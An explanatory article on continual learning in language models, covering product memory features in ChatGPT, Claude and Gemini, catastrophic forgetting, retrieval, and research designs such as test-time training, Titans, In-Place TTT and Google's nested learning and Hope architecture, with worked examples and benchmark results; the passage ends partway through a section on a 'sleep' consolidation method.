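# Continual Learning in Language Models: Test-Time Training, Titans, Nested Learning and Memory Features

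## What can a language model learn after its training, and what do memory features add?

Continual learning means gaining knowledge and skill from a stream of experience without losing what was learned earlier. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, mostly do not do this. They learn during training, and after release they work only with what they learned then and the text they are given. Researchers have proposed several designs to change this. Yu Sun and colleagues developed test-time training, in which part of a model continues training on the text it is reading. Google researchers followed with an architecture called Titans, and then with nested learning, in which different parts of a model learn at different speeds. Companies have shipped memory features, which are simpler and keep notes about a user outside the model.

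### Weights and the knowledge cutoff

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for each token that might come next. Its weights are the numbers inside that function, usually billions of them, and training consists of setting them. The developer runs the model on a piece of text and measures how badly it predicted each next token. That measure is the loss. The developer's software then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. Those slopes together make up the gradient, and a gradient step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

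$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats this step a very large number of times, and then the developer stops and releases the model.

From that point the weights stay fixed, as Wu, Gao and colleagues still assumed in *Select-TTT* (October 2026). The model therefore has a knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends, and its weights hold nothing about later events. If a fact has changed since the cutoff, the weights still hold the old version, and the model may state it with full confidence.

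### The context window

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including the conversation so far, any attached documents, and instructions the user may never see. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* equates a window of 128,000 tokens with a 300-page book. Google's Gemini 3 has a window of a million tokens, according to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026).

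Models can learn a surprising amount from that text. A model given a few sentences in an invented notation will usually continue in that notation. This is called in-context learning, and it involves no gradient step. The output depends on both the weights and the text, so new text changes the model's behavior without changing its weights. When the conversation ends, the model loses the text and whatever it learned from it. The essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

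A model doesn't always use a fact that is in its context window, so the essay is also too generous in crediting the window with perfect recall. Wu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on LongMemEval-S, a set of questions about long chat histories where only a small part of the text contains the answer. It got 33.4% right. Larger and newer models probably do a good deal better.

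### Why not simply keep training?

A toy model shows the problem with updating a frozen model by taking more gradient steps. It predicts whether an animal can fly from two features, whether the animal is a bird ($x_1$) and whether it is a penguin ($x_2$), each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its output is $a x_1 + b x_2$, where 1 means "flies" and 0 means "does not". Suppose that training on robins has left the weights at $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The model then correctly outputs 1 for robins, but it also outputs 1 for penguins, which is wrong.

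If we now train on the penguin alone, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5, one gradient step subtracts 0.5 from both weights, because both features are present. The weights become $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$. The output for the penguin is now exactly 0, as it should be, but the output for the robin has dropped from 1 to 0.5, halfway between flying and not flying. This is called catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when training changes the weights to store new ones. Alternating between robins and penguins would have moved the weights toward $a = 1$, $b = -1$, which give the right output for both birds, but the gradient from a penguin alone contains no information about robins.

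In a real model, many facts and skills share the same weights, so the same thing can happen on a large scale. Mixing old material in with the new helps, as it does with the birds, but someone must keep the old material and pay to train on it again. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which compares eight ways to update a model, describes retraining all the weights as often too expensive for frequent updates. A developer would also have to retest the model after every change, because teaching it one thing can disturb another. Providers also run one set of weights for many users at once, which is a large part of what makes the service affordable, so personal facts such as one customer's allergies shouldn't be trained into those weights.

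### Retrieval

Products therefore leave the weights alone and work on the context. The basic technique is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Before any question arrives, software cuts a collection of documents into passages. A separate model, the encoder, turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the encoder's own training has taught it to give similar embeddings to texts with related meanings. When a query $q$ comes in, the encoder embeds that as well, and the software ranks each passage $p$ by how closely the two lists point in the same direction, commonly by cosine similarity:

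$$\text{sim}(q, p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

The software copies the top few passages into the context window as ordinary text, next to the question. The model then answers much as if the user had pasted them in.

Ranking is the weak point, because a request for a birthday cake recipe does not look much like the sentence "I am allergic to nuts", and the model never sees a passage that ranks too low. One way around this is to let the model write its own searches. In Google's Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to a user's other Google apps, a request for restaurants near a hotel can trigger one search for the trip in recent emails and another for past restaurant bookings. Venkatachary notes that a user's emails and photos often exceed even the million-token window by orders of magnitude. Google calls choosing and condensing what goes into the window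 "context packing".

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

Memory features add a step before retrieval, in which the product writes the notes. The late October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two forms. The newer one continually updates a summary of what seems relevant about the user. The older one, still available to some users, keeps a list of separate "saved memories", which the user can dictate or ChatGPT can add. With either form, ChatGPT may also draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

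Claude keeps a set of topics, each in a short file that the user can read. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves to these files during the conversation, whereas an older version wrote one overall summary every 24 hours. Gemini generates what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalized insights" from the user's stored chats. In November 2026 Google began rolling out a page that displays these insights. Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (2026) reports that they are sorted into categories such as work, relationships and interests. The page paraphrases what the user said. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) describes telling Gemini in Afrikaans about having two cats, which the summary listed in English.

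The model then has to be given the notes. The essay on continual learning describes the usual method, in which software inserts a profile of the user into the context window when a new conversation begins. Products also look up information during a conversation. ChatGPT searches for personal context when that seems likely to improve a response, and may list the sources it used below the response. On paid plans, Claude can search old chats using RAG, and the search appears as a step in the conversation.

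Deleting a remembered fact can be harder than users might expect, because it can be stored in several places. To remove a saved memory, OpenAI tells users to delete both the memory and the chat it came from, along with any copy in files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" does not delete the information from its source. Deleting a Claude conversation also does not delete the memories it produced, but the user can delete topics one by one or reset everything. Gemini users can edit the summary directly. In a notice that predates the summary page, Google tells users to delete a chat if they want Gemini to stop using it.

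### One fact, two conversations

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT, "I am allergic to nuts", and asks for a snack idea. The sentence is in the context window, so the model suggests something without nuts. The product also saves a line to its memory store, perhaps "User has a nut allergy". The model's weights are the same after the chat as before it.

On Thursday the user opens a new chat and asks for a cake recipe. If all goes well, the software finds the saved line and adds it to the context window, so the model in effect receives "User has a nut allergy" and "Suggest a cake" together, and it suggests a lemon cake. Another user who asks the same model for a cake may well get a recipe with almonds.

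Ellis typed an instruction to remove the fact about the cats. Afterwards Gemini could no longer answer how many cats Ellis had, although it could still report that the summary had changed in some way regarding cats. The instruction deleted a line of text and involved no retraining, so the knowledge had been in the note.

Claude would not remember the nut allergy by default, because Anthropic excludes health from memory unless the user opts in. Opting in does not add earlier remarks, so the user would have to mention the allergy again. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* uses a gluten allergy as its example of something a user might choose to include. By contrast, when Memory is on, Google's Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalize its answers.

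Monday's chat could reach some model's weights in one way, as training data. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, and Google trains on chats when its Keep Activity setting is on. That training would affect a later version of the model, for all users, so it doesn't explain how the information about nuts is available to ChatGPT on Thursday.

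A model can also store a fact and then use it badly, a problem Google includes in its list of known issues. For example, Gemini may recommend a steakhouse a week after a user says, "I don't usually eat steak". It may also treat a concert ticket bought for a brother as evidence of the buyer's own taste, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. Venkatachary gives no rates for these failures, so it is unclear how common they are.

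### Can notes teach a skill?

Remembering an allergy is useful, but continual learning also includes getting better at things. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* bears on this, with the caveat that it tested research methods and not the memory of any commercial chatbot. All eight methods started from the same small open model, Qwen3-8B, and met a series of tasks in a fixed order. After each stage the researchers tested the model on every task, including those it had finished and those still to come. From these scores they computed two averages. Let $A_i(j)$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after stage $i$, with $i = 0$ for the untouched model, and let $n$ be the number of tasks. Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier task with the score just after training on it:

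$$B = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j<n}\bigl[A_n(j) - A_j(j)\bigr]$$

A negative $B$ means forgetting. Forward transfer measures whether earlier stages helped with a task the model had not yet trained on, so it sets the score just before that task's turn against the untouched model's score:

$$F = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j>1}\bigl[A_{j-1}(j) - A_0(j)\bigr]$$

Two of the methods change only text, so they are the most similar to product memory. ACE keeps a playbook of advice and edits it entry by entry. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's standing instructions and keeps the versions that score best. One experiment trained each method in turn on using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and answering biology questions, with 500 training examples per task. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40% during the finance stage, but the score fell nearly all the way back during the biology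 stage. ACE was a little steadier but also slipped during the biology stage.

So a system can forget without any change to its weights. Presumably the instructions that suited biology replaced the ones that had worked for finance. Someone could keep the finance version and switch back to it, but that would require a way to decide when to switch.

Changing the weights was not enough by itself. Of the eight methods, only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above the untouched model's level. It retrains all the weights while pulling the model toward its own earlier predictions. In a different test, which involved replacing facts that had changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, methods of this kind had trouble removing the old facts. Notes did better in a web-app test where each action changed the situation for the next. ACE, which uses notes, beat the untouched model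 on task chains of every length, although success still fell as the chains got longer.

This result comes from one model with eight billion weights, and a stronger model might make better use of a playbook. The result also applies more to skills than to facts, because a biology lesson would not affect a note about a nut allergy stored in its own file.

### Three questions for any system

The word "memory" covers all of these arrangements, and three questions help to tell them apart:

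1. Where is the new information stored?
2. Does it survive the end of the session?
3. Does it make the model better at new tasks without making it worse at old ones?

In-context learning keeps information in the context window, so the model loses it when the session ends, even if its performance improved during the session. Product memory saves text outside the model, where it stays until somebody deletes it. The evidence that such notes help on new tasks is mixed, and whether better notes could close the gap is disputed. Test-time training stores information in fast weights, a small set of weights that changes as the model reads. Most such designs reset these weights when the input ends.

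## How can a model train itself on the text it is reading?

Language models need a lot of computation to process long texts. Test-time training grew out of researchers' search for a way to carry information from the earlier parts of a text to the later ones with less computation.

### Why long texts are expensive

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. The attention layer computes a key, a value and a query for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. The key works like a label, the value is the content stored under it, and the query is a search term. For each new token, the layer compares its query with the keys of all earlier tokens and returns a mix of their values, weighted toward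 the closest matches.

Attention keeps every past key and value, so it is good at recalling exact details. But each new token must be compared with all the earlier ones, so the hundred-thousandth token requires about a hundred thousand comparisons. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total.

Recurrent models avoid this by compressing the earlier text into a fixed-size state. They update the state after each token and then discard the token, so the millionth token takes no more computation than the tenth. But the same small state has to summarize more and more text. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Mamba, a popular recurrent model. Tokens late in a text should be easier to predict, because more text comes before them. Mamba's predictions stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens, while a transformer's kept improving up to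 32,000, the longest length in the test.

### A state that is itself a model

Training already compresses an enormous amount of text into a model's weights. Sun and colleagues therefore proposed using training to compress the context as well. In their TTT layer, which takes the place of attention, the state is a small model, and the layer updates it with a gradient step as it reads. In the simplest version the small model is a single matrix, $W$. The layer computes a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$ for each token, much as attention does, and measures how badly $W$ turns the key into the value:

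$$\ell(W) = \lVert W k - v \rVert^2$$

It then takes one gradient step with step size $\eta$:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \, \nabla \ell(W_{t-1})$$

For a query $q$, the layer outputs $W_t q$. If a later query resembles an earlier key, the output tends to resemble the value paired with that key. The numbers in $W$ are called the fast weights, and the rest of the model's weights are called the slow weights.

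Suppose $W$ is a single number that starts at 0, with $k = 1$, $v = 2$ and $\eta = 0.25$. The gradient is $2(Wk - v)k = -4$, so the first step moves $W$ from 0 to 1. If the same pair appears again, the gradient is $-2$ and $W$ moves to 1.5. A query of 1 then returns 1.5 instead of the original 0. Each repeat halves the remaining error. In a real layer, many pairs share the same matrix, so storing one pair can damage another, just as training on the penguin damaged the prediction for the robin.

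Updating after every token is slow, because each step has to wait for the one before. Sun and colleagues computed the gradients for 16 tokens at a time, all starting from the same weights. Larger groups let the hardware do more work in parallel but make the predictions worse. In a model with 125 million weights, switching from one group of 2,048 tokens to groups of 16 improved the predictions more than any other single change they tried.

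### The inner loop and the outer loop

The model learns in two loops. The inner loop is the one in the example, where $W$ changes as the model reads. The outer loop is ordinary training before release, except that the inner-loop updates also run on each training text. This training adjusts the slow weights, including the matrices that produce the keys, values and queries. Sun and colleagues also trained the starting value of $W$ in the outer loop.

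The outer loop therefore determines what the inner loop learns. It can adjust the keys and values so that storing them helps with prediction later in the text. This requires calculating how a change in the slow weights would alter every later gradient step, which complicates training. After release, only the inner loop runs, so the model can store new information but can't improve how it stores it.

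Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut wrote about fast weights in 1987, and in 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a network that learns to control another network's fast weights. Sun and colleagues proved that linear attention, an existing recurrent layer, is a special case of their layer. They contributed a general recipe in which any small network can serve as the state, and tried it with a matrix and a two-layer MLP.

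Sun and colleagues compared their models with Mamba and a transformer, using models of 125 million to 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. With 2,000 tokens of context, the matrix version did about as well as both. With 8,000 tokens, both TTT versions beat Mamba, and they kept improving with more context, up to 32,000 tokens. The MLP version made better use of long texts but ran slowly, a problem that was still unsolved when they presented the work at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

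### Titans: surprise and forgetting

At Google, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, kept the same loss but changed the update. They call the gradient "surprise", since a large gradient means that the new pair differs from what the memory would have predicted. One weakness of the plain update is that the gradient can shrink soon after a surprising event, so the memory may miss important details that follow. Titans therefore carries some of the earlier surprise forward, a technique known as momentum. It also makes the memory fade, which frees up room. Writing $\beta$ for the share of surprise carried forward and $\alpha$ for the share of memory forgotten, the update is:

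$$S_t = \beta S_{t-1} - \eta \, \nabla \ell(W_{t-1}), \qquad W_t = (1-\alpha) W_{t-1} + S_t$$

In the same example with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the first pair again sets $W$ to 1, because there is no earlier surprise and nothing to forget. At the second pair, the gradient contributes 0.5 and the leftover surprise another 0.5, so $S = 1$. Forgetting reduces the old $W$ from 1 to 0.9, so the new $W$ is 1.9, compared with 1.5 in the earlier calculation. Seeing the pair a third time would raise $W$ to 2.26, overshooting the target. In Titans, the network computes these settings from each token instead of keeping them constant, so it can drop the leftover surprise when the subject changes, or clear the memory entirely.

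Behrouz and colleagues tried three ways of combining this memory with attention. In the first, memory as context, the model splits the text into segments. It looks up each segment in the memory and places the results in front of the segment, so that attention covers both. The output of attention then updates the memory. In the second, memory as a gate, the memory and an attention layer limited to recent tokens process the same text in parallel, and a gate combines their outputs. In the third, memory as a layer, the memory processes the text first and passes its output to attention. Memory as context did best on long texts.

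The Titans models had 170 to 760 million weights, and the baselines included a transformer, Mamba, Mamba 2 and TTT layers. In one test, called needle in a haystack, the model has to find a short item hidden in a long, unrelated text. When the item was a number in 16,000 tokens of text, memory as context found it 97.4% of the time, and TTT layers found it 4.4% of the time. Forgetting seems to matter a good deal, since removing it lowered the memory module's long-context accuracy from 92.7% to 85.6% when the module was used on its own.

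Behrouz and colleagues also reported that Titans works on texts of more than two million tokens. That claim seems to rest on BABILong, a harder test in which the model must combine facts scattered through a very long document. A small Titans model outperformed GPT-4 on BABILong, both when given only a few worked examples and after fine-tuning for the task. Google later used a self-modifying version of Titans in Hope, its nested learning architecture.

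### TTT-E2E: training the starting point

Yu Sun's group then dropped the key-value loss in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025). Their method, TTT-E2E, has the model continue its ordinary next-token training on the text it is reading.

People had tried this before, under the name dynamic evaluation. The trouble is that ordinary training looks for weights that predict well as they stand, and those may not be the weights that improve most after a few steps on a new text. TTT-E2E trains the starting weights $W_0$ for that purpose. Its outer loop minimizes

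$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$, and $W_{t-1}$ is what the starting weights have become by then. In a toy model without any attention, updating ordinary starting weights helped only slightly. With starting weights trained for the updates, the toy model did almost as well as one with full attention.

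The full-size version keeps attention but limits it to the last 8,000 tokens. It takes one gradient step per 1,000 tokens and updates only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to preserve what the model learned in training.

Tandon and colleagues trained models with three billion weights on 164 billion tokens. TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, whereas Mamba 2 and another recurrent design, Gated DeltaNet, fell behind as the texts got longer. TTT-E2E also read a 128,000-token text 2.7 times as fast as full attention. But training on 8,000-token texts took 3.4 times as long as with full attention. This is a serious limitation because developers do most of their training on short texts.

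It is less clear that the fast weights remember much detail. When Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens, full attention found it 99% of the time and TTT-E2E found it 6% of the time. A model with only the 8,000-token attention window found it 7% of the time. Most of TTT-E2E's advantage in prediction also came from the early part of each text. The advantage was already there in the first 1,000 tokens, before any fast weight had changed, so at that point it couldn't have come from memory of the text. Tandon and colleagues attribute it to the starting weights, which only need to suit the next stretch of text because later updates will handle the rest.

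These results are hard to reconcile with the high needle scores for Titans. Tandon and colleagues also trained a model closely related to Titans that uses the key-value loss, and it found a hidden number in 16,000 tokens only 43% of the time. That model lacks some of Titans' features and was trained differently, and either difference could explain the gap. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (October 2026), Cai, Hu and colleagues tested a design in which all layers share one fast-weight memory. On average, it beat versions with separate memories. But beyond the 32,000-token length used in training, all their models with a fixed-size state retrieved about as poorly as the attention window alone.

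### In-Place TTT: adapting an existing model

The designs so far generally require training a new model from scratch. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, start from a finished one. The MLP in a modern transformer block ends with a matrix, the down-projection, and they use that matrix as the fast weights in some of the blocks. Attention stays as it was. The model processes a chunk of text, typically 512 to 1,024 tokens, with the current matrix and then updates the matrix for the next chunk:

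$$W \leftarrow W + \eta \, V^{\top} Z$$

Here $Z$ holds the keys, which are the numbers that enter the matrix, and $V$ holds the values, which come from upcoming tokens in the chunk. If "Lovelace" follows "Ada" early in a text, the update makes "Lovelace" more likely when "Ada" appears again. Earlier designs often took the value from the current token, which here would mean storing "Ada" under "Ada".

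Unlike the update in TTT layers, this one also doesn't correct errors. In the one-number example, it would add $0.25 \times 2 \times 1 = 0.5$ each time the pair appeared, so $W$ would reach 2 after four repeats and then keep growing. But the change from each chunk doesn't depend on what the matrix already holds, so the hardware can compute all the changes at once and add them up. Feng and colleagues measured almost no loss of speed and little extra use of hardware memory.

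The model does need some further training to make use of the updates. Feng and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, about 35 billion more tokens of training, and gave an ordinary copy the same training for comparison. These are their scores on RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks that includes needle tests (percent correct):

| Length of text in tokens | 4,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
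|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy | 96.6 | 88.7 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 41.7 |
| With In-Place TTT | 96.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 43.9 |

The gains are modest but fairly consistent. At 64,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.1 points and Qwen3-14B gained 2.7. RULER only tests how well a model uses one long text, so these results don't measure how well In-Place TTT performs on a sequence of tasks.

The benefit nearly disappeared on realistic chat histories. Wu and colleagues found that In-Place TTT raised Llama's score on LongMemEval-S from 33.4% to 33.6% and lowered Qwen3-4B's from 27.2% to 25.4%. They suspected that the model was storing too much irrelevant text, and tested this using the benchmark's labels for where each answer is. Larger updates for the chunks containing the answer raised Llama's accuracy to 37.8%, while larger updates for the other chunks lowered it to 29.6%.

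The paper's own method, Select-TTT, estimates which chunks matter from how strongly each one predicts the words of the user's question, and scales the updates to match. This brought Llama to 37.4% and Qwen to 28.8%. However, the method needs the question when it processes the text. If a user mentions a nut allergy on Monday and asks for a cake recipe on Thursday, the request is not available when the method processes Monday's message.

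Another option is to train the model to keep facts that might matter later. Ordinary training does little to teach this, because predicting the next token seldom requires a fact from thousands of tokens ago. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, added training questions about events in a simulated world, such as where a key is now after someone has moved it. At least 4,096 tokens of other events separated each delayed question from the relevant fact. A test-time training model with 760 million weights scored 31.1% on BABILong with this training, compared with 25.6% when trained on the events alone. Kim and Kothari acknowledge that some of the gain may come from practice at answering questions.

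### What happens when the text ends

When the text ends, the fast weights go back to their starting values. Feng and colleagues reset them between documents so that information from one does not leak into the next, and Cai and colleagues do the same. TTT layers and TTT-E2E also begin each text from the same learned starting weights. The slow weights do not change while the model reads, so it keeps nothing from the text. Titans also has no step that moves information from the memory into the slow weights.

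A chatbot that used one of these designs could store "I am allergic to nuts" in its fast weights on Monday, but if those weights were reset after each conversation, the information would be gone by Thursday. The chatbot would still need a saved note to keep the information between conversations, as chatbots do now.

A developer could save the fast weights instead of resetting them. Tandon and colleagues point to earlier work on a robot that learned from a video stream of its workstation, where skipping the reset led to a much larger improvement. But a chatbot would need a separate copy of the fast weights for each user. In Tandon and colleagues' model with 760 million weights, each copy would contain 88 million numbers.

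## How does nested learning try to make new knowledge last?

Fast weights lose what they stored when the text ends, because no step moves it into the slow weights. Nested learning, which Google researchers presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, adds parts between the two that change at intermediate speeds. New information can then pass in stages from the fast parts to the slow ones. This transfer is called consolidation, a term from research on human memory.

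### A model and its optimizer as one system

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) argue that a model and its optimizer form a single system of learning problems running at different speeds. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most optimizers also keep a summary of past gradients. One such summary is momentum, the running total that Titans uses in its memory. *Nested Learning* treats momentum as a memory that stores gradients, much as fast weights store the current text and slow weights store the training data.

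A short calculation shows why. Call the running total $S$ and the current gradient $g$, and set up a small learning problem whose loss is $S \cdot g$. The gradient of that loss with respect to $S$ is just $g$, so one step of size $\eta$ gives

$$S \leftarrow S - \eta \, g$$

This is the momentum update, apart from the factor that makes old gradients fade. Training with momentum is therefore gradient descent at two levels, one that adjusts $S$ and one that uses $S$ to adjust the weights.

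Much of this redescribes existing methods without changing them, so its practical value depends on the designs it leads to. One such design is an optimizer called M3, which adds a second running total that updates less often. M3 reached a lower loss than two common optimizers, AdamW and Muon, on an image classification task, but it trained language models more slowly than Muon.

The more important idea is update frequency, which is how often a part of the model changes per unit of time. Behrouz and colleagues see only two frequencies in a transformer. Attention takes in every token immediately and exactly, so they give it a frequency of infinity. (The stored text changes, but the matrices that produce attention's keys and values stay fixed.) The MLP blocks hold most of what the model learned in training and never change afterwards, so their frequency is zero. The transformer has no part with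 a frequency in between, which could hold a fact for longer than a conversation but less than forever.

### Hope's first part: a memory that sets its own targets

*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes Hope, the architecture built to test these ideas, as a variant of Titans. In the original Titans, fixed matrices turn each token into a key and a value, which the memory learns to connect. For example, an early layer gives the word "bank" much the same key in a text about rivers as in one about loans.

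Hope replaces the matrices for keys and values with small networks that change as the model reads. Other small networks set the learning rate and the rate of forgetting, and they change too. Each network also generates its own training target, by passing the value $v$ through itself to get a new value $\hat v$. For a network that is a single matrix $M$, the update is

$$M \leftarrow M(\rho I - \eta \, k k^{\top}) - \eta \, \nabla \lVert M k - \hat v \rVert^2, \qquad \hat v = M v$$

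where $\rho$ is the share of the memory to keep and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The term with $k k^{\top}$ partly erases what $M$ already holds under the key $k$. With $\rho = 1$, $\eta = 0.25$ and a key of length 1, it shrinks the stored answer for that key by a quarter and leaves unrelated keys alone. The last term is the familiar gradient step.

A network that generates its own targets could generate useless ones. The outer loop guards against this by training the starting values of all these networks.

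### Hope's second part: blocks that change at different speeds

The self-modifying Titans can adapt in complicated ways, but they can store little. Hope therefore passes their output to a continuum memory system, which is larger and follows a simpler learning rule. The system is a chain of MLP blocks, each with its own update frequency. Each block stays fixed while its gradient steps add up over a set number of tokens, then applies them all at once.

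Suppose that there are three blocks, which update every 16, 256 and 4,096 tokens:

| Block | Updates after token | Updates in the first 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16, 32, 48, … | 256 |
| Middle | 256, 512, 768, … | 16 |
| Slow | 4,096 | 1 |

If a user mentions a nut allergy at token 100, the fast block can first store it at token 112, the middle block at token 256, and the slow block at token 4,096. If the conversation then moves on to tax returns, the fast block may have lost the information by token 1,000, after changing another 55 times. The middle block will have changed only twice since token 256, so it has a better chance of still holding the information.

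Behrouz and colleagues argue that the design should resist forgetting because when an update erases something from one block, a slower block may still have it. They add that the lost knowledge can return, because training at the slower levels sets the starting values of the faster blocks. In one version of the design, a fast block resets to a starting value that the next slower level has learned.

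The argument has two gaps. The slow block's only update combines gradients from 4,096 tokens, so one sentence about nuts may have little effect on it. Also, all three blocks change at token 4,096, so no block keeps its old weights as a backup. This happens at every slow update if each interval is a multiple of the one before it. With other intervals it would happen less often, but it still could.

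In their next paper, *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) concede that catastrophic forgetting can happen when the update periods of all the blocks coincide. They also say that Hope only postpones forgetting, because moving knowledge between blocks does not add capacity. Google's announcement of nested learning had suggested that models might "mitigate or even completely avoid" the problem. The nested learning paper was more cautious and said that forgetting was not solved in general, since a network of limited size has to discard something to make room for new knowledge.

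### Tests on converted Llama models

Developers can add a continuum memory system to a trained model by using the model's MLP blocks as starting values, assigning each block an update frequency, and training the model further. If the learning rate inside the blocks is close to zero, the model behaves as it did before.

Behrouz and colleagues converted two Llama 3 models, with about three and eight billion weights, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models kept their ordinary attention, so they contained the continuum memory system but not the self-modifying Titans. All the tests of continual learning in the nested learning paper used models of this kind, so they are evidence only for the continuum memory system, which is one half of Hope.

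The first test was class-incremental learning, in which a model sorts texts into categories while new categories keep arriving, and must still recognize the old ones. It used three datasets:

- CLINC has about 23,700 requests to a digital assistant. Most of them fall into 150 categories from ten areas, such as travel and weather.
- Banking has customer questions in 77 categories, such as how to reset a card's PIN.
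- DBpedia has short descriptions from Wikipedia in 70 categories, with 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing.

The converted models had the highest accuracy on all three. They beat an ordinary Llama that had the same further training and learned from examples in its context window. They also beat elastic weight consolidation, which limits changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and InCA, which combines in-context learning with a separate learner outside the model. Behrouz and colleagues plotted these results without listing the scores, so the size of the lead is hard to judge.

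The second test used Kalamang and Manchu, two languages that barely appeared in the models' training data. The models were given material on both languages, one after the other, and then translated phrases from each into English. The ordinary Llama did reasonably well when it was given only one language, but when it was given both, its scores fell almost to what they were without any material. The converted model with three extra memory levels nearly matched the ordinary model's one-language scores, and versions with fewer levels did worse. This is the paper's best evidence that the chain of blocks protects earlier learning, although two languages make a very short sequence.

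Adding levels also improved answers to questions about long patient records and research papers. For the slowest block, the paper recommends a setting of 2,000, which was almost as accurate as 512 and needed much less compute. This setting appears to be the number of tokens between updates. If so, the longest-lasting memory in these tests changed every few pages, which falls far short of keeping a fact for months.

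### Hope trained from scratch

The full Hope architecture, with the self-modifying Titans, appears only in tests of models trained from scratch, which measured language modeling and the use of long texts. For the needle-in-a-haystack tests, each model was trained on about 50 billion tokens. The table shows how often, in percent, each model found an item hidden in 16,000 tokens. "Hope with attention" replaces the self-modifying Titans with ordinary attention.

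| Hidden item | Transformer | Hope with attention | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | 79.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Number | 94.2 | 94.4 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Long random identifier | 40.8 | 42.4 | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| One of several labeled items | 61.4 | 60.8 | 8.2 | 14.8 |

Hope did somewhat better than Titans but was still far behind the transformer on everything except the passkey. Adding the memory system to a model with attention made little difference, except on the passkey. Titans found the hidden number less often than in its own paper, probably because the version tested there included attention.

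On BABILong, Hope kept a good score up to ten million tokens, while Titans' score fell quickly after one million. The small models had first been trained on the task, and Behrouz and colleagues note that their scores can drop sharply without that training.

Hope was also a slightly better language model. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, it averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. In a separate comparison, removing the continuum memory system lowered Hope's accuracy from 58.1% to 57.3%, and holding the value-producing network fixed lowered it to 55.1%. No such comparison measured forgetting, so it is unknown whether the self-modifying part helps knowledge last.

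### Sleep: copying knowledge before it is overwritten

Neuroscientists distinguish memory consolidation that begins while a person is awake from consolidation that continues during sleep. Hope imitates the waking kind. The sleep method, which the group posted in June 2026, adds periods when the model stops taking in new text and processes what it has already stored.

Sleep begins when a block is due for an update. The software computes the block's new weights but does not apply them yet. It then adds a small set of new weights, called a low-rank expert, to the next slower block. A low-rank expert consists of two thin matrices instead of one large square one. In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, two matrices with an inner width of 64 have about 524,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million for a full square matrix. A router selects which experts to use for each token.

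There are now two versions of the model. The teacher is the model before the update, and the student has the updated fast block and the new expert. Training adjusts only the new expert until the student's outputs resemble the teacher's, a technique called distillation. In the example, the update will remove the nut allergy from the fast block, so the new expert learns to supply it. The software then applies the update and clears any experts that the fast block had collected earlier, which frees them for new material.

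The student learns partly by writing text and comparing its probability for each token with the teacher's. Behrouz and colleagues found that this stored the knowledge but did not teach the student to use it well. They therefore added an imitation exercise, in which the student sees the start of a text by the teacher and has to continue it. One part of the reward depends on whether the two continuations mean the same thing, and another on how closely the wording matches:

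$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

If both continuations have 50 tokens and it takes ten edits to turn one into the other, this part of the reward is 0.8. Continuations that need too many edits get 0.

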